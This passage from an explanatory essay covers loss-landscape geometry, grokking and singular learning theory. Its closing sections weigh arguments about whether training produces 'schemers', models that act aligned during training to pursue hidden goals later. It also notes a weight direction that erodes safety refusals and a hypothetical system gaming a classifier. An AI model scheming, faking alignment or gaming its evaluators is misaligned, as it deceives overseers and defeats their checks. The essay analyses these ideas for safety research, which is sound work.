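Here θ₁₂ is a third set of weights, which the researchers train so that the loss stays low along the curve. They also argue that some low-loss path always exists if the networks are large enough. According to a comment on a forum post about basins, the proof needs a layer with two hidden units per training example, or 100,000 units for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The curves found by training are better evidence than the proof that such paths exist between networks of ordinary size.

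Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two trained networks have a barrier between them that no symmetry removes, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this for a simplified case with one hidden layer and otherwise support it with experiments. The converse fails, as they acknowledge, because every average of two solutions to a system of linear equations is also a solution. For example, two exact fits of the linear model with parameters (1, 2, t) can give different outputs on (0, 0, 1), yet every average of them is also an exact fit.

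They then tested whether further training on clean images would stop a network from relying on the box. In one case, 60% of the original training images had boxes, and the clean set had 2,500 images. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with a method designed to create a barrier between the old network and the new one.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
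| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the right position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Right box, photograph from another category | 83.4% | 8.8% |

In the last row, accuracy is the share of images that the network labels according to the box. After ordinary fine-tuning at a low or moderate learning rate, no barrier separated the network from its starting point, and it still followed the box. The barrier method stopped the network from following the box, which fits the conjecture. However, the method also trains the network to have similar internal features for images with and without boxes, which directly favours ignoring the box. Lubana and colleagues found that both the barrier and the feature matching were needed.

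### Learning two methods at once

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, fails on new ones for a long time and then fairly suddenly gets them right. The standard example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 is 2. In the basin picture, the network first falls into a basin for memorising, drifts along the bottom and eventually reaches the basin for the general method.

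Mikhail Samin, in *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, argues that this is not what happens. His evidence comes from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who worked out how such a network computes its answers. In Samin's account, training goes as follows:

1. Almost from the start, memorisation determines nearly all of the network's output.
2. The circuit for the general method also begins to form almost immediately, because the gradient points slightly towards it as well.
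3. As the training loss falls, both improve, but the general circuit is still too inaccurate to have much effect on the output.
4. The test loss starts to fall noticeably only when the general circuit is nearly right. The network then relies on it more, and the circuit improves faster.

The sudden change in test results is therefore the late effect of a gradual process, and the network does not have to move between visible basins for it to happen.

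A model with two parameters shows how this is possible:

f(x) = u·g(x) + 3v·m(x)

Let g(x) be the correct answer for every input, and let m(x) be a lookup table that gives the correct answer on training inputs and 0 elsewhere. The model is f(x) = u g(x) + 3v m(x). On the training data, f is (u + 3v) times the target, so the loss is zero wherever u + 3v = 1. If u and v start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error increases v three times as fast as u and stops at u = 0.1 and v = 0.3. The table supplies 90% of every training output, so on a new input the model returns a tenth of the correct answer.

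Pure memorisation (u = 0, v = 1/3) and the pure rule (u = 1, v = 0) lie in the same straight valley, with no barrier between them. A small penalty on u² + 100v² would move the model slowly along the valley to about u = 0.92, while the training loss stayed close to zero. A real network does not start with the general method already built. A commenter on Samin's post suggested that this is why memorising comes first, since a lookup table helps as soon as some entries are right, while modular addition works only when many parts fit together.

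Another commenter objected to the word "basin" and used a stricter definition, in which two networks share a basin only if internal symmetries turn one into the other, so that they have the same intermediate calculations. Each mixture of memorisation and the general method is then a separate basin, and the network passes through dozens of them during grokking. Under this definition each basin does correspond to one algorithm, but the valley u + 3v = 1 contains infinitely many basins, all with zero training loss.

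Commenters also asked whether the results of Juneja and Lubana contradict Samin. They do not necessarily contradict him, because both groups found barriers on straight lines between trained networks, and gradient descent can follow a curved path. Samin was unsure how far the grokking result extends. It comes from a small network with far more parameters than its task requires, and he thought large language models might behave differently.

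### Random changes to large language models

Researchers can change the weights of a single large language model and measure how much change it tolerates before its performance drops, whereas retraining it a hundred times to look for clusters is impractical. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to every weight of models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015 left accuracy at 84% on mathematical word problems and 76% on general knowledge questions. At 0.001, the model still refused every harmful request in a safety test. Its coding score declined more gradually, from 88% without noise to 80% at 0.003 and 45% at 0.005, then reached zero at 0.006. The region where performance stayed stable was nearly twice as wide in a 32-billion-parameter model as in the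 7-billion one, and almost absent in a model with 0.5 billion.

The researchers also searched for the most damaging direction and moved the weights along it by the same total distance. All the scores collapsed at the shortest distance they plotted.

Random steps can miss a rare but important direction, as in the spiral experiment by Maddox and colleagues. Adding noise of 0.003 to each of 7 billion weights produces a step of length 251, but typically moves the model only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance. A step of the same length straight along that direction moves it more than 80,000 times as far. Unlike random noise, training can follow such a direction.

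"The same capabilities" meant the same scores on four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for coding and AdvBench for safety. Each answer counted as right or wrong, or as safe or unsafe. When Chen and colleagues used the probabilities of answers instead, the surface was smooth and the flat-bottomed basin disappeared. Inside the basin, the altered copies all refused a request for help with hacking, but they worded their refusals differently. Models in the basin therefore need not share a preimage, and the basin is a region of stable test scores rather than constant training loss.

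An unchanged score on one test also doesn't guarantee an unchanged score on another. Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights in the direction that training on insecure code would take them, and separately in the direction that training on secure code would. MMLU accuracy held up for about the same distance in both directions. The safety score dropped much sooner in the insecure direction, so over part of that distance the model kept its general knowledge but no longer reliably refused harmful requests. Testing only general knowledge would have missed this, and the four tests could also miss other changes.

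Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on a model's score after any change to the weights, including the most damaging one. The bound applies to the average score of noisy copies of the model, which has to be measured separately for each test. For the safety test, it covers changes of length up to about 0.01, but the smallest fine-tuning run they measured moved the weights by 0.071. Stability under small changes is also weak evidence about what happens in longer training, as the swings between checkpoints in the 2026 study by Wen and colleagues showed.

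### What a barrier is evidence for

If a barrier remains between two networks of the same architecture after their units are aligned, the networks probably fit the data by different internal calculations. That is a reason to expect them to behave differently on some new inputs, but it does not show which ones. Juneja and colleagues could connect their clusters to word overlap and syntax only because HANS already existed.

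The absence of a barrier is much weaker evidence that two networks generalise alike. Even within the larger BERT cluster, the standard deviation of HANS accuracy was 11 points. Two models one standard deviation above and below that cluster's average would differ by 22 points, slightly more than the 20.5-point gap between the two clusters' averages.

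## Does singular learning theory close the gap?

Most of the evidence that flatness or barriers predict generalisation consists of correlations within particular groups of networks, whereas singular learning theory has proofs. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe, with his students and collaborators, has developed it over more than twenty years as a theory of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every parameter setting instead of choosing one. It starts with initial probabilities, called the prior, and adjusts them according to how well each setting predicts the data. The adjusted probabilities are called the posterior.

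Many standard theorems in statistics assume that changing a model's parameters always changes its predictions. Statisticians call a model singular if it breaks this assumption. ReLU networks are singular because rescaling a unit changes the parameters but not the outputs.

### Why second derivatives mislead

The volume of parameters with loss below ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε falls, and the exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. In an ordinary model with d parameters, the loss near its minimum is close to a sum of d squares, so λ is d/2. If the curvature in some direction is zero, the second derivatives no longer determine λ. The table compares three losses with a single parameter w between −1 and 1.

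| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | Width of the region with loss below 0.01 | Width below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

At the minimum, the second derivative is zero for both w⁴ and a completely flat loss, but λ differs between them. Some earlier researchers measured flatness by the logarithm of the product of all the curvatures. *The Local Learning Coefficient* points out that this is undefined for neural networks, because a single zero curvature makes the product zero.

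Watanabe's general formula for the volume is

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the first two rows of the table, m is 1. For the loss (θ₁θ₂)², the zero-loss points form two crossing lines. At the crossing λ is still 1/2 but m is 2, so the volume is larger by a logarithmic factor.

The coefficient λ is also about the number of extra bits needed to specify parameters within a loss limit each time that limit is halved, once the limit is small. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gave a simple example in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan. If the loss of a ten-parameter model is a sum of ten squares, λ is 5. If it is a sum of eight squares, the other two parameters don't affect the loss and λ is 4.

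These definitions use the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole distribution the data come from. The training loss is only an estimate of it.

### How a Bayesian learner trades loss against complexity

After n examples, a Bayesian learner weights each parameter setting by its prior probability times e^(−nℓ), where ℓ is the setting's average loss. (The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.) Let Z be the total weight of a region around a solution. Only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the solution's loss contribute much, and their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ. So Z is roughly e^(−nℓ)·n^(−λ), and taking logarithms gives Watanabe's expansion:

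−log Z = nℓ + λ log n + smaller terms

This quantity is the free energy, and the region with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the expansion to show that a simpler but less accurate solution can be the more probable one until there is enough data. Suppose solution U has a loss of 0.101 and λ = 50, and solution V has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 100. Using natural logarithms, the two main terms add up to:

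| Examples | U | V | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,471 | 1,921 | U |
| 100,000 | 10,676 | 11,151 | U |
| 1,000,000 | 101,691 | 101,382 | V |

V becomes more probable than U when n/log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, which here is 50/0.001 = 50,000. That happens at about 671,000 examples. The change is abrupt because the totals are logarithms, so a small difference between them means a large ratio of probabilities. With 10,000 examples, U is more probable than V by a factor of about e⁴⁵⁰.

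The smaller terms move the crossover a little. If V's region had 1,000 times as much prior weight, V would overtake U about 7,500 examples earlier. These terms can matter more in models with smaller coefficients. Murfet told Filan that in one toy network he had studied, the constant term was not negligible at the sample sizes used.

If two solutions have equal loss, the first terms cancel and the one with the lower λ is more probable at every n, as far as the main terms go. What the solutions do outside the data distribution makes no difference. Take a model with one parameter,

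f(x) = w²(1 − w)·x + 100w·ReLU(x − 2)

and suppose that the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the targets are 0 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ReLU term is zero for all such inputs, so the loss exceeds its minimum by w⁴(1 − w)²/6. Both w = 0 and w = 1 are perfect solutions. Near w = 0 the loss grows like w⁴, so λ is 1/4, and near w = 1 it grows like a square, so λ is 1/2. With a uniform prior from −1 to 2, and leaving aside chance variation in the noise, w is about 6.5 times as likely to be near 0 as near 1 after 10,000 examples. After 100 million examples it is 65 times as likely.

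On input 3, the first solution returns 0 and the second returns 100. If we replace 100w with 100(1 − w) in the formula, the first returns 100 and the second returns 0. The loss, both coefficients and the posterior probabilities stay the same.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute λ exactly for most networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* estimates it by adding noise to the weights around a solution while the loss gradient and a pull towards the solution keep them close. The estimate is

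nβ × (average loss of the noisy settings − loss of the solution), with β = 1/log n

The two simple losses show why this works. If the noisy settings follow a distribution proportional to e^(−nβw²), the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴ the same calculation gives 1/4.

The researchers checked the method on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, because mathematicians know their true coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. For language models, there are no known true values to compare with. Murfet said he trusted changes in the estimates during training more than their absolute size.

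The researchers also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. Most of the runs reached a training loss close to zero, so the estimates differed even between networks with similar training losses. But the researchers varied the training settings, not λ itself, so the settings could have affected λ and test accuracy separately, as they can with sharpness. The test images also came from the same source as the training images.

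### What the theorems cover

The main theorem about generalisation concerns the Bayesian predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by posterior probability. As n grows, its expected error on new examples approaches the lowest error the model can reach plus λ/n, where λ is the coefficient for the whole parameter space, set by the most degenerate of the best solutions.

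In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of parameters. With a million parameters and a million examples, the excess error would be about 0.5. If λ were 5,000, the excess error would be about 0.005. A singular model can therefore have far more parameters than its data would seem to support and still generalise well.

Several assumptions separate this result from the networks people train:

- The learner is Bayesian. Developers use SGD, which ends at one parameter setting. Murfet said that the relation between the two remained unsolved and that he did not expect a solution soon.
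- The result describes the limit of large n. The formula does not say how large n has to be for a particular network.
- The loss must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The loss of a ReLU network is not, because of the corners.
- The new examples come from the same distribution as the training data.

Some experiments suggest that SGD can behave like a Bayesian learner. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe one by Carroll and colleagues (2025), who trained small transformers to do linear regression from examples in the prompt. The networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. The expansion predicts this order if further training has the same effect as more data. The experiment also shows that training can end at a solution that fits the training data more accurately but does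 not generalise.

No amount of data removes the last assumption, because it is part of the definitions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* writes the model's probability for an input x with output y as p(y | x, w)·q(x), where q is the input distribution. Only the first factor depends on the parameters w. If q(x) is zero, the product is therefore zero whatever the network outputs on x. A standard condition of the theory requires all the best parameter settings to agree "almost everywhere", but this allows them to differ on any set of inputs with probability zero.

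Some versions of the theory rule out such inputs. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every possible text has a positive probability. A network's output on a rare text then affects the population loss, but only in proportion to the text's probability. If that probability is one in a billion, a training set of a million independent examples has only a 0.1% chance of containing the text.

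### Skalse's criticism

In 2023 Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had worked on generalisation in neural networks, published a criticism of the theory. He accepted that a Bayesian learner ends up near solutions with a low coefficient, but denied that these have to be simple functions or ones that generalise well. His example is a model that learns polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

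The functions x⁴ and 1 both fit the single training example f(1) = 1. Most people would call the constant 1 simpler, but Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, because it needs only one nonzero parameter and the long products of parameters can be zero in many ways.

The example needs a small repair. If the data come from the whole range of x and the true function is one of these polynomials, each of the five terms contributes 1/2 to λ, whether its product is zero or not. So λ is 5/2 for both functions, and the extra freedom around x⁴ appears only in the multiplicity. (With the single training example, λ is 1/2 at every solution.) Skalse's point does hold if we make the factors in each product equal:

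f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂²x³ + θ₃³x² + θ₄⁴x + θ₅⁵

A term whose true coefficient is zero now contributes 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 or 1/10, depending on the power. The total is about 1.14 if the true function is x⁴ and 1.54 if it is the constant 1. Writing the same polynomials with the powers in the opposite order would swap the two totals.

*The Local Learning Coefficient*, in a passage partly written as a response to Skalse, gives an even clearer case. Let f₁ be a simple function, f₂ a random lookup table, and w a parameter between 0 and 1:

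f(x) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

The coefficient λ is 1/2 for the simple function (w = 1) and 1/16 for the lookup table (w = 0). The paper agrees with Skalse that a preference for low λ does not by itself explain why neural networks tend to find simple functions. It adds that such examples seem contrived, because the weights of a real network are more like the source code of an algorithm than a parameter that mixes two ready-made algorithms.

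In the discussion under Skalse's post, defenders of the theory replied, among other things, that λ measures how much information a particular model needs to refine a nearly correct solution, and was never meant to measure the complexity of a function by itself. Kolmogorov complexity is relative too, since the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Skalse answered that he knew this, and that it was why he thought nobody could infer generalisation from λ without further assumptions.

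Another reply concerned symmetries, which are parameter changes that leave the function unchanged. In the polynomial model, the same kinds of change do this at every parameter setting, but neural networks also have some that work only at certain solutions. Suppose a ReLU network computes a line with possible bends at x = 1, 2 and 3. If the slope is the same on both sides of 2, the bend at 2 is invisible and can move anywhere between 1 and 3 without changing the function. A function with fewer visible bends therefore leaves more parameters free. Similarly, if a network with three hidden units generated the data, a network with four has a spare unit and so has more ways to fit the data exactly.

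Skalse thought it likely that low λ goes with simplicity in neural networks, but he pointed out that this is a fact about the parameter-function map, which is how a network's parameters determine its function. In his view, networks generalise because this map favours simple functions, and anyone who assumes that no longer needs singular learning theory to explain generalisation.

One defender then made the more ambitious suggestion that the loss landscape might already contain all the information relevant to which features of neural networks are universal. Skalse asked whether this meant the landscape for a small dataset or for infinite data. He guessed that the claim was false for a small dataset. For infinite data, he first wrote that the landscape does determine the parameter-function map over the data distribution, but he later corrected himself. Different parameter-function maps can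 have the same loss landscape. If the target is x, the models x + w and x − w both have a squared error of w² at every w, but at w = 1 the first returns x + 1 and the second returns x − 1.

Skalse's correction allows one exception. If a task has two categories and no noise, and we know the loss of every parameter setting on each input separately, we can tell which category each setting chose, because a wrong answer must be the other category. But this too covers only inputs that the source can produce, so it does not help with cases like the silent unit, whose effect appears only beyond the training data.

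Skalse also doubted that the most degenerate points matter as much in practice as in the limit of infinite data. Take the loss (θ₁θ₂)², with both parameters between −1 and 1, and consider the area where the loss is below some threshold. As the threshold shrinks, this area gradually concentrates around the origin, where the two lines of solutions cross. Both parameters are within 0.1 of zero in 55% of the area when the threshold is 10⁻⁸, and in 69% when it is 10⁻¹². The relevant threshold for n training examples is about 1/n, so the 69% figure corresponds to roughly a trillion examples. Skalse's own example was the loss min(|θ₁|, |θ₂|), which has the same two lines of solutions but is not analytic. For that loss, the share of the area near the origin stays at about 10%, however small the threshold becomes.

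Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed Skalse's claim that the theory abstracts away from the prior and the parameter-function map. The learning coefficient λ depends on both, he replied, and on the true distribution. He argued that the polynomial example gives a strange answer because the theory takes its strange parameterisation into account. He also cited Watanabe's proof that the expected Bayesian error approaches λ/n, which is a result about generalisation. Forré suggested that people in deep learning wanted answers to other questions, such as what happens with finite data and SGD.

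Forré is right about the theorem, but it leaves Skalse's question open. In the repaired polynomial model, the expected error is about 1.14/n if the true function is x⁴ and 1.54/n if it is the constant 1. The theorem correctly describes how fast this learner would learn each function, but does not explain why the functions people want networks to learn should be the ones with low coefficients. In the discussion, Murfet likewise thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse agreed, and both expected the theory to be more useful for studying how abilities form during training.

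### Measuring geometry on other data

The coefficient depends on the data distribution, so researchers can also calculate it for a distribution other than the training one. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues did this for a small language model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024). They replaced the training loss with the loss on a chosen set of texts, and could also hold most of the weights fixed and vary only those of one component.

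The components were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Two of them were induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" occurs again, they help predict "B". At the end of training, these two heads had nearly identical coefficients on the training data. On computer code, one had a clearly higher coefficient, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Wang and colleagues then switched off each head to see which predictions got worse. The examples that depended most on the head with the higher coefficient contained more punctuation and special characters, as expected.

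The new data showed a difference that the geometry of the training loss did not. Wang and colleagues caution that their method assumes the network is at a local minimum of the loss, which they usually cannot verify. The definition also requires a local minimum of the loss on the chosen data, and a network trained on other data may not be at one. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than the exact values. The volume estimate of Scherlis and Belrose does not need a minimum of the loss, because it is based on changes in the outputs.

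Baker and colleagues ask a related question: how would a component change if the training data shifted slightly towards some other kind of text? They call the answer a susceptibility. Let L be the loss on the original data, ΔL the loss on the new texts minus L, and φ the quantity of interest. The susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where Cov is the covariance across noisy copies of the network. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of new data without training on it. Suppose L is w²/2, the loss on the new texts is (w − 1)²/2, and φ is w itself. Then ΔL is 1/2 − w, so χ equals the variance of w, which is 1/(nβ) here. Calculating the effect directly gives the same answer. If a share h of the data comes from the new texts, the average of w moves from 0 to h, a rate of 1, and the definition of susceptibility divides this rate by nβ.

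Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a transformer with 3 million parameters, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. In these experiments, φ measured how much the loss rises when only one head's weights change. They then looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. The strongest pattern was common to all the heads and seemed to reflect where words begin and end. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for less than 2% in either layer, but it separated the heads known to work together on induction from all the others in four separately trained models.

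*Structural Inference* therefore recovered a structure that researchers had already found by other means. This is a useful check, but it is not yet a prediction of unfamiliar behaviour. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and reports 510 interpretable groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities. About half of them match features found by sparse autoencoders, another method for identifying what a network represents. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the calculation to find which changes to the data would produce a desired change inside the model.

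A susceptibility describes only the first-order effect of a very small shift in the data, averaged over networks close to the current one. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) notes that measuring this effect is different from observing what a network does when training continues. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of the sampling settings on their estimates is still poorly understood.

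All these methods need someone to choose the other data. Wang and colleagues chose code because they already expected induction patterns to be common there, and Baker and colleagues start from a list of datasets that the researcher supplies. Anyone who has chosen an input can also run the network on it. The geometric measurements can also show which components are responsible for the behaviour on the chosen data and how that behaviour might change with more training. The table of susceptibilities covers only the kinds of input that someone thought to include.

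## What follows for arguments about whether training produces a safe model?

Developers can run a network on any input they think of, but a test is only useful if the network would behave the same way outside it. Some AI safety researchers worry about models that would behave differently. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, calls a model deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training only so that it can get through training and later pursue its own goal. Researchers also call such a model a schemer. Hubinger borrows a comparison from Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a large company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, while the schemers want the company for their own purposes and act just like the helpful candidates until they have the job.

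### The argument in terms of preimages

A schemer and a model with the intended aims would be an extreme case of two networks with the same training behaviour and different outputs elsewhere. The argument that training will produce the schemer goes as follows:

1. A model with the intended aims and a schemer can give the same outputs on every training input.
2. If they have the same architecture, their parameters then lie in the same preimage and have the same training loss. The loss gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.
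3. Training is more likely to end in the larger or flatter parts of a preimage.
4. Schemers fill more of the preimage than models with the intended aims.
5. Training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

| Step | Can the shape of the training loss support it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same training outputs | No | Evidence that the architecture can compute both functions, and that a schemer could tell training from later use |
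| 2. Same preimage and loss | It follows from the definitions | Exactly equal outputs |
| 3. Larger or flatter parts are likelier | Partly, since researchers can estimate volumes and curvatures | Knowledge of the starting weights and the path of training |
| 4. Schemers fill more of the preimage | No | The outputs of the networks in each region on inputs outside the training data |

Step 2 is an idealisation, because a language model outputs probabilities, and two models with different aims would rarely output exactly the same ones across billions of words. If the outputs are only nearly equal, small differences in loss can also affect which model training finds. Models that learn by acting raise a further difficulty, because their actions help determine which inputs they receive. Hubinger deals with this by counting everything before the first opportunity for a catastrophic action as training.

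Step 3 is a form of the volume hypothesis, for which the evidence is mixed. But even a perfect measurement of volume would not show whether step 4 is true. Suppose one region fills 90% of a preimage. Calling it the region of schemers is a claim about outputs in situations that the training data does not contain. In the one-parameter model with solutions at w = 0 and w = 1, changing the formula swapped the two solutions' outputs on the input 3 without changing how probable each solution was. If an output of 100 stood for a harmful action, the more probable solution would be safe in one version and harmful in the other.

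Geometry alone doesn't show whether training will produce a safe model. The reassuring argument is that it will, because networks that generalise well fill most of the preimage. This argument has the same gap as the alarming one. The experiments on volume counted a network as good if it did well on held-out images. A schemer would also pass that kind of test, so a large volume of "good" networks could include schemers.

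### Hubinger's case that training favours schemers

Hubinger bases his argument on inductive biases in general. He thinks nobody understands these well, so he considers two accounts of them. In both, the training tasks are so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. The open question is why the model acts on that understanding.

In one picture, the path of training matters a great deal, as the differences between the BERT runs suggest. Hubinger uses the example of a game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level:

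1. Early in training, the model learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right instead of getting the coin.
2. Its knowledge of the world improves faster than these substitutes do. Eventually it knows more about what training rewards than its own goals reflect.
3. Turning the substitutes into exactly the intended goal would take many small corrections. Turning one of them into a long-term goal is a single small change. A model that wants coins for ever has a reason to do whatever training rewards now, so that it can get more coins later.
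4. From then on, the model behaves equally well whatever its long-term goal is, so gradient descent stops changing the goal.

Step 4 describes a flat direction. The goal is like the silent unit's output weight in that gradient descent does not change it, though a penalty on the weights could.

This account is coherent, but each step is a guess about which change would improve performance most at that point. Hubinger considers only one path to each type of model and calls the account simplified. The BERT runs show that training can end in different places, but they are not evidence that training would follow this path.

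In the other picture, training finds much the same simple solution whatever path it takes. Hubinger treats a model as a combination of knowledge about the world, a procedure for making plans and a goal. Models that do well all need about the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in how long a description their goal needs. The intended goal may need a long description, while a schemer can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one. Simplicity therefore favours the schemer more as the intended goal gets more complicated.

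A schemer has to work out repeatedly that doing what training rewards serves its goal, which takes extra computation. Hubinger doubts that developers could make much use of this disadvantage. In a translation experiment, the smallest networks that fitted the training data had the highest test loss, which suggests to him that selecting for little computation harms generalisation. But the experiment varied network size, which only indirectly measures how many steps of reasoning a network performs.

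Hubinger's best guess is that training favours schemers in both pictures, but he says the size of this bias is unclear. He expresses it in bits. If each bit doubles the odds, a bias of 10 bits makes a schemer about 1,000 times as likely as a model with the intended aims, and he thinks fairly simple measures might overcome that. With a bias of 10,000 bits, the ratio has more than 3,000 digits, and developers might need a fundamentally different way of training.

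### Counting schemers and counting overfitters

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote two versions of a similar argument from Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. In the strict version, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, while other models need fairly specific goals to score well. There are therefore more possible schemers, so we should expect training to select one. In the hazy version, which Carlsmith finds more convincing, there simply seem to be many ways to be a schemer and still score well, so the possibility that training produces one deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids them. Carlsmith concedes that this version is "not especially principled".

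Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10 to the power of 430,096,561 different input-output tables fit the training data. Almost all of them give wrong answers to nearly every other problem, yet trained networks do learn to add. The strict argument fails here because it gives every possible function equal weight, which is also why the no-free-lunch theorem has little bearing on real learning.

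Hubinger answered that the comparison counts the wrong things. Many programs can compute the same function, and a simple function has more of them, because it leaves more of each program free to vary. Imagine that every program is a string of 20 bits:

| What the program does | Bits it needs | Free bits | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule of addition | 5 | 15 | 32,768 |
| Follows one of 1,000 wrong tables that fit the data | 20 | 0 | 1,000 |
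| Pursues the intended goal | 15 | 5 | 32 |
| Schemes for whatever long-term goal the free bits specify | 8 | 12 | 4,096 |

Although there are 1,000 wrong tables and only one rule of addition, 97% of the programs that fit the addition data apply the rule, so counting programs predicts that learning will generalise. In the lower half of the table, the same method gives 128 scheming programs for each program with the intended goal. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the discussion under the essay, arguing that counting goals and preferring short descriptions amount to the same argument, because whatever a short description leaves out can take any value.

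The result depends on how many bits each program needs. If scheming took 10 more bits, perhaps to recognise when it is safe to misbehave, there would be only 4 such programs against 32 with the intended goal. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith gave more weight to the extra reasoning that scheming requires than to the simplicity of a schemer's goal. The example also counts strings of bits, which neural networks are not. Hubinger agreed that the right count would be over the network's actual parameter settings, and said that nobody understands that space well enough to do it. So by Hubinger's account, step 4 of the preimage argument is unproven, although he believes its conclusion.

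Belrose and Pope also doubt the assumption, in the last row of the table, that a network has a separate place for a goal. They think training produces a collection of habits that depend on the situation, which people may or may not find it useful to describe as a goal. Keeping planning ability separate from any particular goal takes extra capacity, because the network has to store information that matters only for goals it does not have.

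They illustrate this with a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the model proposes an enormous number of plans, they expect the system to choose ones that exploit errors in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating, but not to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. The example shows that combining an explicit score with a powerful search doesn't necessarily produce a strategic agent. It is weaker evidence about a model trained to complete long and varied tasks, where strategic planning can improve the score. Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York.

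### What successful generalisation says about scheming

A network that has only memorised the sums in its training data fails on new ones, so developers can detect the problem with held-out examples. A scheming model would get the new sums right. The success of neural networks on held-out data therefore refutes the prediction that they will overfit, but it is weak evidence that they will not scheme.

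Carlsmith gave a related analogy. Suppose a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all we know is that Bob ate out on Saturday. It seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. We then learn that he recently went golfing, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting gave the wrong answer about his leisure, but his golfing is little evidence of what he likes to eat. Evidence about his taste in food would be much more useful than either count.

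Evidence of that kind would show that gradient descent favours or disfavours whatever distinguishes schemers from other models. Belrose and Pope offer two considerations:

- Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would find it hard to carry out the chains of reasoning that scheming needs.
- Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue.

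These are claims about which functions a network's parameters tend to produce, so they address the step that geometry does not establish. But Belrose and Pope mention them only briefly. Language models learn to reverse an answer because of a single word such as "not", so a general preference for smooth functions does not rule out a sharp response to a small cue. Belrose and Pope's estimate that scheming has perhaps a 0.1% chance or less of arising spontaneously is much more confident than this evidence justifies.

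### Random according to what?

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute with Bertrand's paradox, a classic problem in probability. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle. What is the probability that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle?

| Way of choosing the chord | Probability |
|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
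| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the chord | 1/4 |

All three methods seem to treat every possibility equally, but they give different answers because each spreads the probability evenly over different things. Similarly, the probability of scheming can depend on whether one counts goals, functions, programs or parameter settings. The post concludes that people should be sceptical of confident predictions, optimistic or pessimistic, about the motives of future AI systems.

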